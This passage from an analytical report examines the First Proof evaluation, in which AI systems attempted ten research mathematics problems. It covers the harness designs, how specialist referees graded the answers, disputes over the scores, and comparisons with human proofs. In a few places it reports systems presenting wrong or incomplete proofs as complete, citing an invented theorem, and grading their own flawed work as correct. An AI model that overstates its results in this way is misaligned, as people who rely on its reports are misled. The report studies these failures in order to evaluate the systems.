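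Human experts verified the proof, and a version of the main argument in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, confirms the exponent. Béla Bollobás and Imre Leader had announced years earlier that 2/3 was not the best possible exponent, but they never published the work. Schmitt and colleagues don't know what bound the two had obtained and don't claim priority over them.

In the practice runs, ProofCouncil often got stuck trying to fix one gap in a proof when it needed a different approach. The team suggests running several writers and critics in parallel to explore more strategies, but this would cost a lot more.

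### The UCLA harness

The UCLA entry, officially called the Moonshot Harness, has no connection with the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Eight students and six senior researchers, including Tao, developed it. Abouzaid and colleagues identify its base model as GPT-5.5 Pro and link to the source code, but they don't describe the stages a proof goes through. They say the harnesses in the test tried to check citations, but with poor results.

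Going by the logs, the UCLA harness generated more than 40 times as much text as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did on the same ten problems, so it must have done far more than ask for one proof and submit it. It also generated about four times as much text on P8 as on P1, which suggests that how much work it did depended on how a problem was going.

The UCLA harness used the same base model as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and no models from other companies, so comparing these two systems is the best way in the batch to judge what a harness adds. The effect of ProofCouncil's harness is harder to judge, because any improvement could come from its procedure or from the other models it consulted. But even the UCLA comparison rests on one run of ten problems, and the two systems used different prompts.

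### Momus and its technical faults

Momus began as a system for contest mathematics. Dang and colleagues described it in a February paper, when its best version ran on Gemini 3.0 Pro. For the June test, Sanjeev Arora and Liam Fowl of Princeton entered a version that ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The February paper explains the ideas behind the system, though the June code may differ in its details.

Its prompts ask the model to write out a debate between several named characters. The system takes its name from one of them, a fussy critic named after Momus, a fault-finder in Greek myth.

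The Princeton team wanted to fix two problems with programs that repeatedly write, grade and revise a proof. In what they call a "cognitive plateau," the grader keeps finding flaws and the solver can't repair them all, so the proof stops improving. In a "cognitive well," the revisions make a wrong proof look better and better until the grader accepts it. Dang and colleagues cite an earlier system whose internal grader gave perfect marks five times to its answers on 28 of 30 contest problems, though most of those answers were completely wrong. ProofCouncil had both problems. It got stuck repairing gaps during practice, and its returning critic accepted the incomplete proof of P10 seven times.

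In the February design, Momus first writes roughly four proofs in parallel. A separate copy of the model grades each one out of seven, with instructions to assume a proof is wrong until it is shown to be right. The program accepts a proof if it gets full marks in three independent gradings.

If none does, the program looks for claims that the best proofs rely on but don't prove. It turns each claim into a separate problem and starts two fresh attempts, one to prove it and one to disprove it. Neither attempt has access to the original proof, so a persuasive but wrong argument can't influence the result. The program saves whatever it proves and gives it to the next group of solvers. One solver starts without this material, in case the whole approach was a mistake.

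Suppose a proof claims, without proof, that a certain function is always positive. An ordinary grader might call the missing argument a small gap, and the solver might spend several rounds trying to fill it. In Momus, one of the fresh attempts might instead prove that the function is sometimes negative, which gives the next solvers a reason to abandon the approach.

With Gemini 3.0 Pro, the system scored 67.1% on 30 hard problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad, more than double the score of the next best public pipeline. But the team had developed its basic prompts on about a dozen contest questions, while ProofCouncil's developers practiced on 33 open research problems. A method that works on contest problems may not carry over to research, where the missing step can be as hard as the original problem.

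The June run also had technical faults. According to Abouzaid and colleagues, the Momus team found signs of a timeout or a race condition in at least four calls to the model. A race condition is a bug that appears when tasks running at the same time finish in an unexpected order. The faults corrupted the runs, and one sign of this was that the program had inserted disclaimers into some of its output.

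The official report doesn't say which problems this affected. P9 is a plausible candidate, since Momus began its answer by calling it a partial solution, but most of the answer read as if it were complete. On P1 and P8, Momus tried to prove false statements. A timeout is a less likely explanation for that, although a corrupted call early in a run could have misdirected the later work. Bugs probably don't explain all nine failures.

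But the result is weak evidence about Gemini 3.1 Pro. The April screening had put the model at a disadvantage, and faults unrelated to mathematical ability then affected the run. First Proof tested GPT-5.5 Pro both with and without a harness, but it did not test Gemini 3.1 Pro alone, with one prompt per problem, under the same conditions. Without that comparison, there is no way to tell how much of Momus's poor score was due to the model and how much to the program around it.

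## How the mathematicians graded the answers

First Proof did not grade the answers to its February problems, which mathematicians discussed on a message board. The organizers soon found that some answers were nearly impossible to check, according to Moskowitz. For the second batch of problems, they recruited specialists to referee every answer, much as a journal would.

### Referees and blinding

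The people who wrote each problem suggested mathematicians who knew the field well enough to judge the answers. After several rounds of invitations, three had agreed for each problem, 30 in all. They met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June. First Proof kept their names secret and barred photographers.

The editors replaced the names of the systems with random animal names, such as Ocelot, Badger and Marmot, and only the editors knew which system was which. They assigned two or three referees to each answer depending on how intricate it looked, partly going by quick opinions from the problem authors. Referees could ask one another clarifying mathematical questions but had to make their own judgments. They gave most weight to correctness and also commented on novelty, writing and citations. The editors then read the reports and chose a single verdict for each answer.

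Abouzaid and colleagues describe this as "double blind" review, a term journals use when authors and referees don't know each other's identities. But the editors, who made the final decisions, knew whose answer they were judging.

### The four grades

Referees and editors used the same scale:

| Grade | Meaning | Counts as solved? |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any disagreements are about style | Yes |
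| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct | Yes |
| Major revisions | A flaw in carrying out the strategy, which would take significant work to fix | No |
| Reject | A strategy that can't clearly be saved | No |

The boundary between minor and major revisions matters most because it determines whether a problem counts as solved. When referees asked where it was, the editors told them to imagine that a mathematician who knew the area had repaired the error or gap. The grade was minor revisions if the referee would trust the repair without reading it, and major revisions if the referee would want to check it.

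A referee found one step of 2B unclear, but this was a minor problem because the step follows immediately from a formula in linear algebra textbooks. The approach in 10A was also correct, but the verdict was major revisions. One referee estimated that an expert would need between two days and a week to rewrite the proof and fix everything.

So a "solved" problem is one where the AI's proof was good enough for an expert to finish without supervision, though the proof could still contain a mistake. The UCLA team later tabulated all 100 of the referees' recommendations in a paper on a newer harness, *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Of these, 28 were for minor revisions. In 17 of the 28, the referee thought the mathematics was right and objected only to the citations. In the other 11, the referee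 flagged a mathematical error or gap. At least one referee flagged an error or gap in nine of the 17 answers that passed.

Some of these flags must have been for very small things, since two referees flagged 9B and the editors wrote in their summary that it had no technical errors. Still, Jiang and colleagues are right to warn in their survey that "minor revisions" does not mean ready to publish. Scientific American calls the threshold "somewhat murky."

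The editors also ruled that a correct and comprehensible proof could not be graded below minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations. This kept the test focused on whether AI can prove things, but made the scale more lenient than a journal's in one respect. Parts of 2A followed a published paper by Richard Schwartz, the author of P2, line by line without citing it. Abouzaid and colleagues say a journal would probably have rejected a human submission like that immediately, yet 2A passed. In October, First Proof scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately.

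The scale did not work as well for partial answers. ProofCouncil's partial answer to P4 made some progress, but the editors rejected it, as they did ChatGPT's answer with its invented theorem. ProofCouncil's answer to P3 was also partial, yet all three referees recommended minor revisions and it passed. The difference is defensible, since P4 asked for a proof of a specific statement, while nobody has a full answer to P3. But none of the four definitions covers an answer that is correct but incomplete, and one of ProofCouncil's six passes depends on how the referees graded such an answer.

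### Two difficult cases

P8 concerns an ordered collection of sets with a symmetry that reverses the order. The problem is to determine whether this symmetry extends to a larger collection of geometric objects that contains the first, and it does. In 8A, ProofCouncil gave a formula for the extension, then relied on a claim that the objects the formula produces always fit inside one another in the right way. It presented this claim as a known fact and cited two papers, but one proves only a special case and the other is irrelevant.

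The referees spent a lot of time on this gap. They came to think that the missing claim was probably true and had some ideas for proving it, but agreed that a proof would take substantial work. They then debated which grade to give. The answer needed major revisions if the gap was a flaw in carrying out a good strategy, but it should be rejected if nobody knew how to prove the claim, because then the strategy couldn't clearly be saved. Two referees recommended major revisions and one recommended rejection, and the editors chose rejection. Either grade is a fail, so the decision did not affect ProofCouncil's score.

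The decision on 7B affected a score. P7 asks whether a certain space can always be shrunk continuously to a point, and the UCLA harness correctly answered no, with a counterexample. But its proof used the word "admissible" throughout without defining it. The referees assumed it meant a condition from the problem statement, and on that reading the argument was correct. They also found the answer far too long, with misleading citations. It was the only one of the 39 answers that they agreed was correct but unfit to publish.

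Two referees recommended minor revisions for 7B and the third recommended major revisions. The editors chose minor revisions, which follows from their rule if the proof was comprehensible. One could question whether it was, since the referees had to supply a definition themselves. If the editors had chosen major revisions, the UCLA harness would have solved four problems instead of five.

### How far the referees agreed

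7B was also the only answer on which the referees disagreed about whether it should pass. They agreed on this for each of the other 38, and for at least 30 answers they also agreed on the exact grade. The table below shows the rest.

| Answer | System | Referees' recommendations | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | ProofCouncil | Flawless, minor | Minor |
| 1B | UCLA harness | Flawless, minor, minor | Minor |
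| 1C | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Flawless, minor | Minor |
| 4A | ProofCouncil | Major, reject | Reject |
| 7A | ProofCouncil | Flawless, flawless, minor | Flawless |
| 7B | UCLA harness | Minor, minor, major | Minor |
| 7C | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Flawless, minor, minor | Flawless |
| 7D | Momus | Flawless, minor, minor | Minor |
| 8A | ProofCouncil | Major, major, reject | Reject |

These recommendations come from the table by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, which differs slightly from the text of the official report. According to the text, all the referees of 1B and 1C recommended minor revisions, and 4C had three referees, while the table lists two. These differences don't change which answers passed.

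The editors used some discretion. 7C and 7D received the same three recommendations, but the editors judged 7C, from ChatGPT, essentially flawless and asked for minor revisions to 7D, from Momus. They may have had a good reason, since 7D used notation that most mathematicians would consider incorrect. Both answers passed. The editors could not have tilted the results much without overruling unanimous referees, although they knew which system was which and OpenAI had donated to the project. The only pass that depended on their judgment was 7B, which helped UCLA.

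The agreement among referees is a little less impressive than it looks, because people who discuss a proof together are more likely to agree about it. The referees met in person and could ask each other questions, and on 8A they evidently discussed the grade as well as the mathematics.

### Possible bias and missed errors

Letting problem authors suggest referees is hard to avoid in fields where only a few dozen people can follow the argument. But authors may suggest people who think as they do, and these referees may mark down an unfamiliar approach. The results show little sign of this. ProofCouncil's proof for P5 took a different route from the human one, and all three referees called it essentially flawless. Three systems gave different solutions to P9, none of which matched the authors' solution, and all three passed.

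The identity of at least one referee can be guessed. In a review of 2B, the referee complains that, since the answer cites other papers, "it is pretty shocking that mine is not." The missing paper was Schwartz's, so he seems to have graded answers to his own problem. An author has an interest in how much credit the answers give to earlier work, but this made no difference to the score, as all three referees of 2B recommended minor revisions.

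Referees also read more than one answer to the same problem. One review of 1B quotes the referee's own review of a similar answer, and the referees of P7 compared the four answers by how closely each resembled a human mathematician's work. Reading answers side by side helps a referee apply the same standard to each. But a mediocre proof may look better next to a terrible one, and a referee who has just worked out an idea in one answer will find it easier to follow in the next.

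The blinding hid which AI had written each answer, but the referees knew that all of the answers came from AI. First Proof did not mix in any human proofs, so there is no way to tell whether the referees were harder or easier on AI than they would have been on a colleague. Unlike the problem authors in the spring, the AI systems had no chance to revise their proofs in response to the referees.

Perhaps the biggest worry is that the referees missed mistakes, which would have made the AI systems look better than they were. According to Scientific American, refereeing a typical proof takes half a year or more. Here each referee had three or four answers to read in a two-day meeting, some up to 12 pages long, although grading did not formally close until 8 June. Six of the 17 answers that passed had only two referees. Other specialists can look for missed mistakes in the published answers and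 reports.

### Checking was the hard part

Abouzaid told Moskowitz that one of the main findings was "how hard it is to check these solutions." Williams told Scientific American that grading an AI-generated proof was "kind of a painful, thankless task."

Some correct answers were so strange or clunky that a mathematician needed hours to decipher them, Moskowitz reports. All three referees judged 6B essentially flawless, but one warned that its technical arguments were so tangled and unmotivated that it was "quite difficult to check line-by-line." 7C mentioned the method used for its main calculation only in a single passing word near the end. None of the answers to P2 or P7 had a figure, although both problems are in areas where mathematicians rely on pictures.

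Wrong answers could be even harder to check, because the mistake was often in the part with the least explanation. Srivastava said the referees noticed an odd "texture," with plenty of citations for routine steps and less detail where the argument was difficult. In 5C, for instance, ChatGPT applied a theorem as if it held at every point. The theorem can fail on a negligible set of points, and the whole difficulty of the problem lay in those exceptions. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have trouble finding this error.

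### Can AI do the grading?

Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, including Abouzaid, used the June referee reports to test whether a language model could take over some of this work (*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, 2026). They turned 16 of the 39 answers into a test called FirstProofGradingBench, in which a model has to find the errors that the human referees found.

On First Proof's advice, they first left out one system whose proofs each contained many errors. This must have been Momus, because the test includes answers from the other three. Of the remaining 29 answers, they kept the three that every referee had called essentially flawless (5A, 6B and 6C) and the 13 that every referee had placed at major revisions or below. They left out the other 13, which had all passed but with at least one referee asking for minor revisions. GPT-5.5 then merged the referees' reports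 into a list of 24 distinct errors and matched each one to a passage in the proof.

The study compared two ways of using GPT-5.5 as a referee. In the simpler one, the model reads the whole proof and lists the errors it finds. In the other, called pseudo-formalization, the model first rewrites the proof as small pieces, each with its own assumptions, conclusion and argument. It then checks each piece separately, assuming the results that piece relies on. A final step compares the objections with the original proof, in case the rewriting introduced an error. The idea is that a model is less likely to overlook a bad step when it examines only a short passage. With both methods, the model could search the web, but the researchers blocked GitHub and First Proof's website, where it could have found the referees' reports.

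| Method, one run | Share of the referees' errors found | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the whole proof | 54% | 76% |
| Pseudo-formalization | 66% | 77% |

Precision falls when a model reports errors that are not on the referees' list. Repeating the piece-by-piece check and pooling the results raised the share of errors found from 66% to 71%, but repeating the simpler method hardly helped. There were only 24 errors, so the gap between the two methods in a single run was about three errors.

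The absolute numbers are less reliable than the comparison. GPT-5.5 also decided whether an error the model reported was the same as one on the referees' list. When Barkallah and colleagues checked eight of these matches by hand, they disagreed with two, on 5C and 8A. If a quarter of all the matches were wrong, pseudo-formalization would have found only about half of the errors. But the study treats the referees' list as complete, and a referee who has found a fatal flaw has little reason to look for more, so some of the model's apparent false alarms may have been real errors.

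A more basic limitation is that the study left out every answer that a referee had marked for minor revisions. The hardest and most important decision in June was whether a flawed proof needed minor or major revisions, and the study couldn't test whether a model can make it. The study also included only three correct proofs, too few to establish how often a model would reject a good one. So GPT-5.5 could have helped the June referees find suspicious steps, but the study provides no evidence that it could have replaced them.

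Having an AI grade its own work is riskier. In September the UCLA team ran its newer harness on the same ten problems. In one variant, the AI agents that proposed each step also reviewed it, and they rejected 3 of 831 submissions. A new AI reviewer then re-examined 206 of the accepted submissions and rejected 20, and the team withdrew that variant's solution to P5. The 206 were not a random sample, and no human specialist checked the second reviewer's decisions.

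## How many problems each system solved

The editors judged that ProofCouncil solved six of the ten problems, the UCLA harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved five each, and Momus solved one. The table lists every verdict from Abouzaid and colleagues, with passes in bold.

| Problem | ProofCouncil | UCLA harness | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Momus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 Computability theory | **Minor** | **Minor** | **Minor** | Reject |
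| P2 Discrete geometry | **Minor** | **Minor** | **Minor** | Reject |
| P3 Discrete probability | **Minor** | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| P4 Metric geometry | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| P5 Stochastic PDEs | **Flawless** | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| P6 Lattice theory | No answer | **Flawless** | **Flawless** | Reject |
| P7 Combinatorial topology | **Flawless** | **Minor** | **Flawless** | **Minor** |
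| P8 Matroids | Reject | Major | Reject | Reject |
| P9 Algebraic combinatorics | **Minor** | **Minor** | **Minor** | Reject |
| P10 Von Neumann algebras | Major | Reject | Major | Reject |
| **Solved** | **6** | **5** | **5** | **1** |

Seventeen of the 39 answers passed, five as essentially flawless and 12 with minor revisions. Three needed major revisions, and the editors rejected the other 19, including nine from Momus. Of the 29 answers from the three systems built on GPT-5.5 Pro, 16 passed.

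### Solved and unsolved problems

Seven problems had at least one passing answer. All four systems solved P7, and all but Momus solved P1, P2 and P9. The UCLA harness and ChatGPT solved P6. Only ProofCouncil solved P3 and P5, and its answer to P3 was partial.

Jiang and colleagues point out in their survey that seven out of ten is a total across four systems, not a 70% score for any one of them. To get all seven, a mathematician would have had to run ProofCouncil and one of the other two GPT-5.5 Pro systems, then work out which answers to trust. That second step is not trivial, because a system can present a wrong proof as complete, as ChatGPT did on P5.

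The totals also depend on the passing grade. If only essentially flawless answers counted, ProofCouncil and ChatGPT would tie at two, the UCLA harness would have one and Momus none. These answers cover only three problems (P5, P6 and P7). If answers needing major revisions also counted, ProofCouncil would have seven, ChatGPT and the UCLA harness six each, and Momus one, and only P4 would remain unsolved.

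The UCLA harness and ChatGPT solved the same five problems. If each had solved five of the ten at random, the chance of a match would be 1 in 252. The two share a base model, so the model and the problem seem to have mattered far more than the program around the model. Their verdicts differed on only three problems, and on each of those either both passed or both failed. ChatGPT did better on P7 and P10, and the UCLA harness did better on P8.

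One official conclusion, from Abouzaid and colleagues, is that academic teams can design harnesses that improve on the mathematical quality of their base models. In terms of problems solved, the evidence for this is ProofCouncil's success on P3 and P5. The UCLA harness solved no problem that ChatGPT hadn't solved with a single prompt.

No system solved P4, P8 or P10 in June. In September, the UCLA team's newer harness, Ansatz, produced proofs of all three that its own AI verifier accepted, according to Jiang, Zhang and colleagues. Ansatz ran on a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. P4 took two attempts, and the operators forced a consultation on strategy before the second. The human solutions had been public since June, but the team blocked web access during the runs. Human specialists did not grade these proofs, so the results aren't comparable with the June passes.

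### ProofCouncil's missing answer to P6

ProofCouncil lost its answer to P6 to server errors, which continued until the program timed out. One error message included a suggestion to retry the request.

Abouzaid and colleagues "find it plausible" that ProofCouncil would otherwise have received a verdict of essentially flawless, because it is based on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which got that verdict on P6, and because it did at least as well as ChatGPT on every other problem. The referees' recommendations support the second reason, since ProofCouncil's grades were better on at least five of the nine problems both systems answered and worse on none. The UCLA harness, also built on GPT-5.5 Pro, got the same verdict on P6, which further supports their view.

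There are two reasons for doubt, however. First, a harness can do worse than its base model. The editors rejected the UCLA harness's answer to P10 but asked for major revisions to ChatGPT's. Second, capable systems can fail on P6. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues ran Ansatz and four cut-down versions of it on the June problems, all with GPT-5.6 Sol. Four of the five solved P6, and the one that failed had no access to strategic advice from a separate model call. ProofCouncil did have a source of advice, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that success on P6 was likely but not certain.

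ProofCouncil solved six problems in the test, but seven is probably a better estimate of what it could do, because a mathematician who lost an answer to a server error would run the program again.

### The retry for ChatGPT

ChatGPT got a second attempt at P6. Abouzaid and colleagues mention this only in a footnote about running times, and they don't say what went wrong the first time.

Judging by the token log, the retry on P6 may have run under slightly different conditions. On each of the other nine problems, ChatGPT's input was between 60,000 and 150,000 tokens, far more than a one-page question and a short prompt, presumably because the model was reading material it had looked up. On P6 the logged input rounds to zero, although the amount of output was normal. Either the model looked nothing up or the log is incomplete. If it worked without references, the retry was no easier than a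 normal run.

There are practical reasons for treating the two systems differently. Sending ChatGPT's single prompt again was simple, while ProofCouncil was a long-running program whose error-recovery code was arguably part of the test. The rules also required each system to process all ten problems without further interaction. But the fault was in OpenAI's service, not in ProofCouncil's mathematics, and the referees did not meet until three days after testing ended, so there seems to have been time to run one problem again.

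The difference in treatment made ProofCouncil's lead look smaller. If both systems had received a retry and ProofCouncil had solved P6, ProofCouncil would have led seven to five. If neither had received one and ChatGPT's first attempt had produced nothing usable, ProofCouncil would have led six to four. Its lead would have been two problems in either case, compared with one in the official verdicts.

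Other tests avoid this difficulty by fixing a rule in advance. In *QEDBench* (2026), a benchmark of university-level proofs, a model that gives no answer because of a timeout or connection error gets up to three more attempts, and scores zero if they all fail. The zero is meant to reflect the model's failure to produce output under real-world conditions. A rule like this would still need adapting for harnesses, which make many calls and often have built-in retries, but it would have settled most of the question before anyone knew the results.

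### Why the published scores differ

Publications disagree about the June scores, and most of the disagreement comes from P6.

| Source | ProofCouncil | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Treatment of P6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abouzaid and colleagues, June | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 | No credit for the missing answer; ChatGPT's retry counts |
| Scientific American, June | "six or seven" | "four to five" | Not mentioned |
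| Schmitt and colleagues, July | 6 of 10, or 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 | Left out when comparing the two systems |
| First Proof, October | 7 (implied) | 5 (implied) | Apparently credited to ProofCouncil |

Scientific American attributes the uncertainty to answers on the border between minor and major revisions. That doesn't explain the uncertainty about ProofCouncil, whose referees agreed on which of its answers should pass. Its total reaches seven only if it gets credit for P6.

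The explanation is more plausible for ChatGPT's "four to five," though its passes were also unanimous. ChatGPT's answer to P2 attributed a result to the wrong source, but the referees didn't lower the grade because the reference was easy to fix. If they had been stricter, ChatGPT would have had four passes. Leaving out the retried answer to P6 also gives four, as Schmitt and colleagues found when they dropped P6 from their comparison. The article doesn't say which problem was in doubt. The only answer whose referees disagreed about whether it passed was the UCLA harness's solution to P7, and Scientific American gives no score for that system.

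The same article says that "six to seven" of the problems were solved by at least one AI. The official figure is seven, and ProofCouncil's missing answer to P6 can't change it because two other systems solved that problem. Excluding the partial answer to P3 would explain a count of six, but it would also lower ProofCouncil's score by one.

Castelvecchi ranks the UCLA harness second and OpenAI's ChatGPT third, although both had five passes. There is no obvious reason for this order in the verdicts. ChatGPT had two essentially flawless answers and the UCLA harness had one, so using those to break the tie would put ChatGPT ahead. The UCLA harness would be ahead if ChatGPT's retry didn't count, but Castelvecchi doesn't mention the retry. His ranking matches the order of the labels A to D, which First Proof assigned in the order that the teams' participation was confirmed.

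In October, First Proof announced that ProofCouncil had solved nine problems and the underlying OpenAI model seven, each "two more problems" than in the previous batch. That implies scores of seven and five in June, but the official June verdicts gave ProofCouncil six. The organizers seem to have since given it the credit for P6 that they had called only plausible in June. The press release doesn't mention the change.

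### What ten problems can show

Even with an agreed score, ten problems leave a wide range of possible success rates. The 95% confidence intervals below assume that the ten were drawn at random from a large pool of similar problems, and that each system had a fixed chance of solving a problem from that pool. Each interval gives the range of values for this chance that fit the observed score reasonably well. The intervals use Wilson's method, a standard choice for small samples.

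| System | Solved | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 6 | 31% to 83% |
| ProofCouncil, with credit for P6 | 7 | 40% to 89% |
| UCLA harness | 5 | 24% to 76% |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | 24% to 76% |
| Momus | 1 | 2% to 40% |

ProofCouncil's score is about equally consistent with a system that solves a third of such problems and one that solves four-fifths. Raising the score from six to seven, the change that caused so much confusion, shifts each end of the interval by less than ten percentage points. First Proof did not choose its problems at random, and the intervals don't account for any bias this introduced.

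All the systems worked on the same problems, so comparing them problem by problem is more precise than checking whether their intervals overlap. Only the problems that one system solved and the other didn't help to separate the two. ProofCouncil alone solved P3 and P5, and ChatGPT alone solved P6. If the two systems were equally good, each of these problems would be like a fair coin toss, and a two-to-one split is the most even result that three tosses can give. The exact version of McNemar's test therefore gives a p-value of 1, which means no evidence of a difference. If ProofCouncil is also given credit for P6, the split becomes two to nothing and the p-value falls to 0.5. That is still practically no evidence, because two fair coin tosses match half the time.

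The UCLA harness solved the same problems as ChatGPT, so comparing ProofCouncil with either one gives the same numbers. There is no difference between the UCLA harness and ChatGPT to test.

Momus did much worse, but even this gap is hard to establish with ten problems. ProofCouncil solved five problems that Momus did not, and Momus solved none that ProofCouncil did not. The p-value is about 0.06, just above the conventional cutoff of 0.05. If ProofCouncil were given credit for P6, it would fall to about 0.03. Even if one system solves every problem the other does, it must solve at least six more for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Technical faults in Momus's run also affected its result, and a statistical test can't correct for them.

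The difference between ProofCouncil and ChatGPT was not statistically significant, so the test can't establish that ProofCouncil would do better on another ten problems. That doesn't mean the systems were equally good. The solutions to P3 and P5 are real successes, and ProofCouncil's proof of P5 impressed specialists who read it.

First Proof also ran each system only once, apart from the retry, so nobody knows how much the scores would vary between runs on the same problems. The September experiments give a rough idea of how easily scores can change. Ansatz and its four cut-down versions fully solved between six and nine of the June problems, by their developers' count. All five solved P1, P2, P7, P8 and P9, but results varied on P4, P5, P6 and P10. The developers changed the settings between versions and report one set of results for each, so the effect of the settings can't be separated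 from luck.

A test would need roughly 230 problems to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between ProofCouncil and ChatGPT if the June pattern held, with ProofCouncil alone solving 20% of problems and ChatGPT alone solving 10%. About 40 would be enough if ProofCouncil solved every problem that ChatGPT did, as it did in June when credited with P6. Forty problems would take four rounds of First Proof at ten problems a round, and the teams would have to leave their systems unchanged throughout.

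## The correct proofs and how they compare with the human ones

An answer could pass without an original argument. Abouzaid and colleagues name three problems (P3, P5 and P9) on which AI systems found arguments different from the human ones. These account for five of the 17 passing answers. Most of the others followed the human proof or, on P2, a published one.

### P6 and P1: much the same ideas

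P6 is about trees, which are networks of points (vertices) and edges with no loops. Each vertex has a whole-number weight. The tree determines a lattice, a regular grid of arrows in a space with one dimension per vertex. Each vertex has its own arrow, whose squared length is the vertex's weight. Arrows for neighboring vertices have an inner product of −1, so they meet at an obtuse angle, and all other pairs are at right angles. Adding and subtracting these arrows produces the rest of the lattice.

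An arrow is irreducible if it is not the sum of two nonzero lattice arrows that meet at a right angle or less. For example, an arrow of weight 1 is always irreducible, because the squared lengths in this lattice are positive whole numbers and two such arrows would add up to one with a squared length of at least 2. The problem is to prove that if exactly one vertex has a weight smaller than its number of neighbors, then at least one vertex has an irreducible arrow.

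Greene and McCoy prove that either the exceptional vertex is irreducible or the tree has an endpoint of weight 1. They work with the dual lattice, a finer grid that contains the original one. If the exceptional vertex were reducible, a related element of the dual lattice would either be reducible too or belong to the original lattice. They rule out the first case using the shape of the tree and an estimate that goes back to Gustav Kirchhoff. The second case can happen only if the tree has an endpoint of weight 1.

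The referees had no mathematical objections to the passing answers, from the UCLA harness and ChatGPT, but they were less happy with how the proofs were written. One referee said ChatGPT followed the same general strategy as Greene and McCoy's human proof, but "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out." Another wrote that the UCLA proof tended to "power through things stream of consciousness style." That referee thought the proof gave little insight but found it fairly routine to check, though a colleague found it difficult. Either AI proof would be enough for someone who only needs the result, but someone hoping to adapt the method to another problem would learn more from Greene and McCoy's.

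P1 also led to familiar ideas. It concerns infinite mathematical structures and their symmetries, the rearrangements of their elements that preserve all the relations between them. Kalociński and Slaman asked for a structure with two properties. Any description of the structure, together with some fixed extra information, must be enough to compute every symmetry. But no finite list of reference elements can be enough to define every symmetry by formulas of a certain simple kind, even given where the symmetry sends those elements.

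Such a structure exists. The usual way to build one would be a diagonal argument, which rules out the possible definitions one by one. The human proof instead modifies the rational numbers under addition, and has a geometric motivation. The referees thought ProofCouncil's ideas were very similar to those in the human proof. The UCLA and ChatGPT answers resembled each other and published work that neither cited.

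ChatGPT wrote the clearest answer to P1, and the referees thought it was perhaps slightly clearer than a typical human paper. The UCLA answer used the same ideas but proved statements that no mathematician would bother to prove, which made the argument harder to follow.

### P7: four counterexamples

P7 starts with a string of letters and inverse letters that cancels to nothing, such as a b b⁻¹ a⁻¹. Arcs drawn above the string pair each letter with an inverse. There may be several ways to pair them. If a, a⁻¹, a and a⁻¹ appear in that order with other letters in between, the first can pair with the second and the third with the fourth, or the first with the fourth and the second with the third.

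If one arc joins the first to the third and another joins the second to the fourth, the arcs cross. There are two ways to cut them at the crossing and reconnect the ends, and these give the two pairings above. Sarkar and his co-authors built a space from such drawings. Each allowed drawing without crossings is a point, each drawing with one crossing is an edge between two points, each drawing with two crossings is a square, and so on in higher dimensions. The problem is to determine whether the resulting space can always shrink continuously to a single point.

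The authors quickly proved that every loop in the space can shrink to a point. They couldn't prove the same for spheres, so they looked for a counterexample and found one immediately. The surface of a ball shows why the result for loops wasn't enough. Any rubber band on it can slide to a point, but the whole surface surrounds a hollow and can't shrink to a point without tearing.

All four systems found a string for which the answer is no, and their examples differed only slightly. ProofCouncil proved the most, because it identified the whole space for its string as a sphere. One referee said most topologists would choose this approach. The other systems used homology, a standard method for counting holes, to detect a hollow.

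The referees cared more about the writing here because the mathematics was right in every answer. One called ProofCouncil's answer "the closest facsimile to one that might be written by an actual mathematician." Another ranked ChatGPT's among the two best written. Momus wrote that a calculation "structurally mandates" a hole, a phrase one referee found "especially egregious." All four answers explained standard facts at unnecessary length and skipped some of the less standard steps.

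Solving P7 is weak evidence of originality. A counterexample takes one suitable string and a finite calculation, and the authors found theirs easily once they stopped trying to prove the opposite. According to Sarkar, the hard part was understanding a definition that appeared to be completely new. All four systems understood it with no earlier paper on this exact space to draw on.

### P9: three formulas for the same numbers

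The task in P9 is to find what certain numbers count. The simplest case starts with polynomials in n variables and treats as zero every polynomial that has no constant term and stays the same when the variables change places. With two variables, x + y and xy both become zero, so y equals −x and x² is zero. Only 1, x and their combinations remain. With three variables, one independent polynomial of degree 0 remains, along with two of degree 1, two of degree 2 and one of degree 3.

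The numbers 1, 2, 2, 1 also count the ways to order three objects, sorted by how many pairs are out of order. One ordering has no pairs out of order, two orderings have one pair, two have two pairs, and one has three. Mathematicians call this a combinatorial interpretation. It gives a concrete reason the numbers are never negative, and often helps prove other things about them.

Corteel and Lentfer asked about several sets of n variables at once. The counts then become combinations of Schur polynomials, one for each way of stacking rows of boxes with no row longer than the one above. The problem is to interpret the coefficients of the polynomials whose boxes form a hook, a single row and a single column that share a corner. Only the single-row case, which gives the 1, 2, 2, 1 above, had a known answer.

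The human proof uses a trick from Lentfer's doctoral work. It replaces the many sets of ordinary variables with one set of ordinary variables and one set of anticommuting variables, which change the sign of a product when two of them are swapped. This smaller system still determines every hook coefficient. The proof then uses a method of Sagan and Swanson that pairs positive terms with negative ones so that they cancel, leaving a collection of objects to count.

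Three AI systems gave correct answers, and each counted something different:

| System | Objects counted | Referees' opinion |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | Ordered set partitions, which divide the n objects into groups and put the groups in order | The nicest of the AI answers; simpler than the human one, but more contrived |
| UCLA harness | A permutation together with a partition | Slightly unnatural, since the two parts have no real connection |
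| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | An ordered set partition together with two whole numbers | Slightly unnatural because of one of the extra numbers |

This is consistent, because different collections can have the same size. For example, there are five ways to balance three pairs of brackets and five ways to cut a pentagon into triangles along its diagonals. Ordered set partitions were a sensible place to look because there are 13 of them for three objects, and the system of polynomials in Lentfer's trick also has dimension 13 when n is 3.

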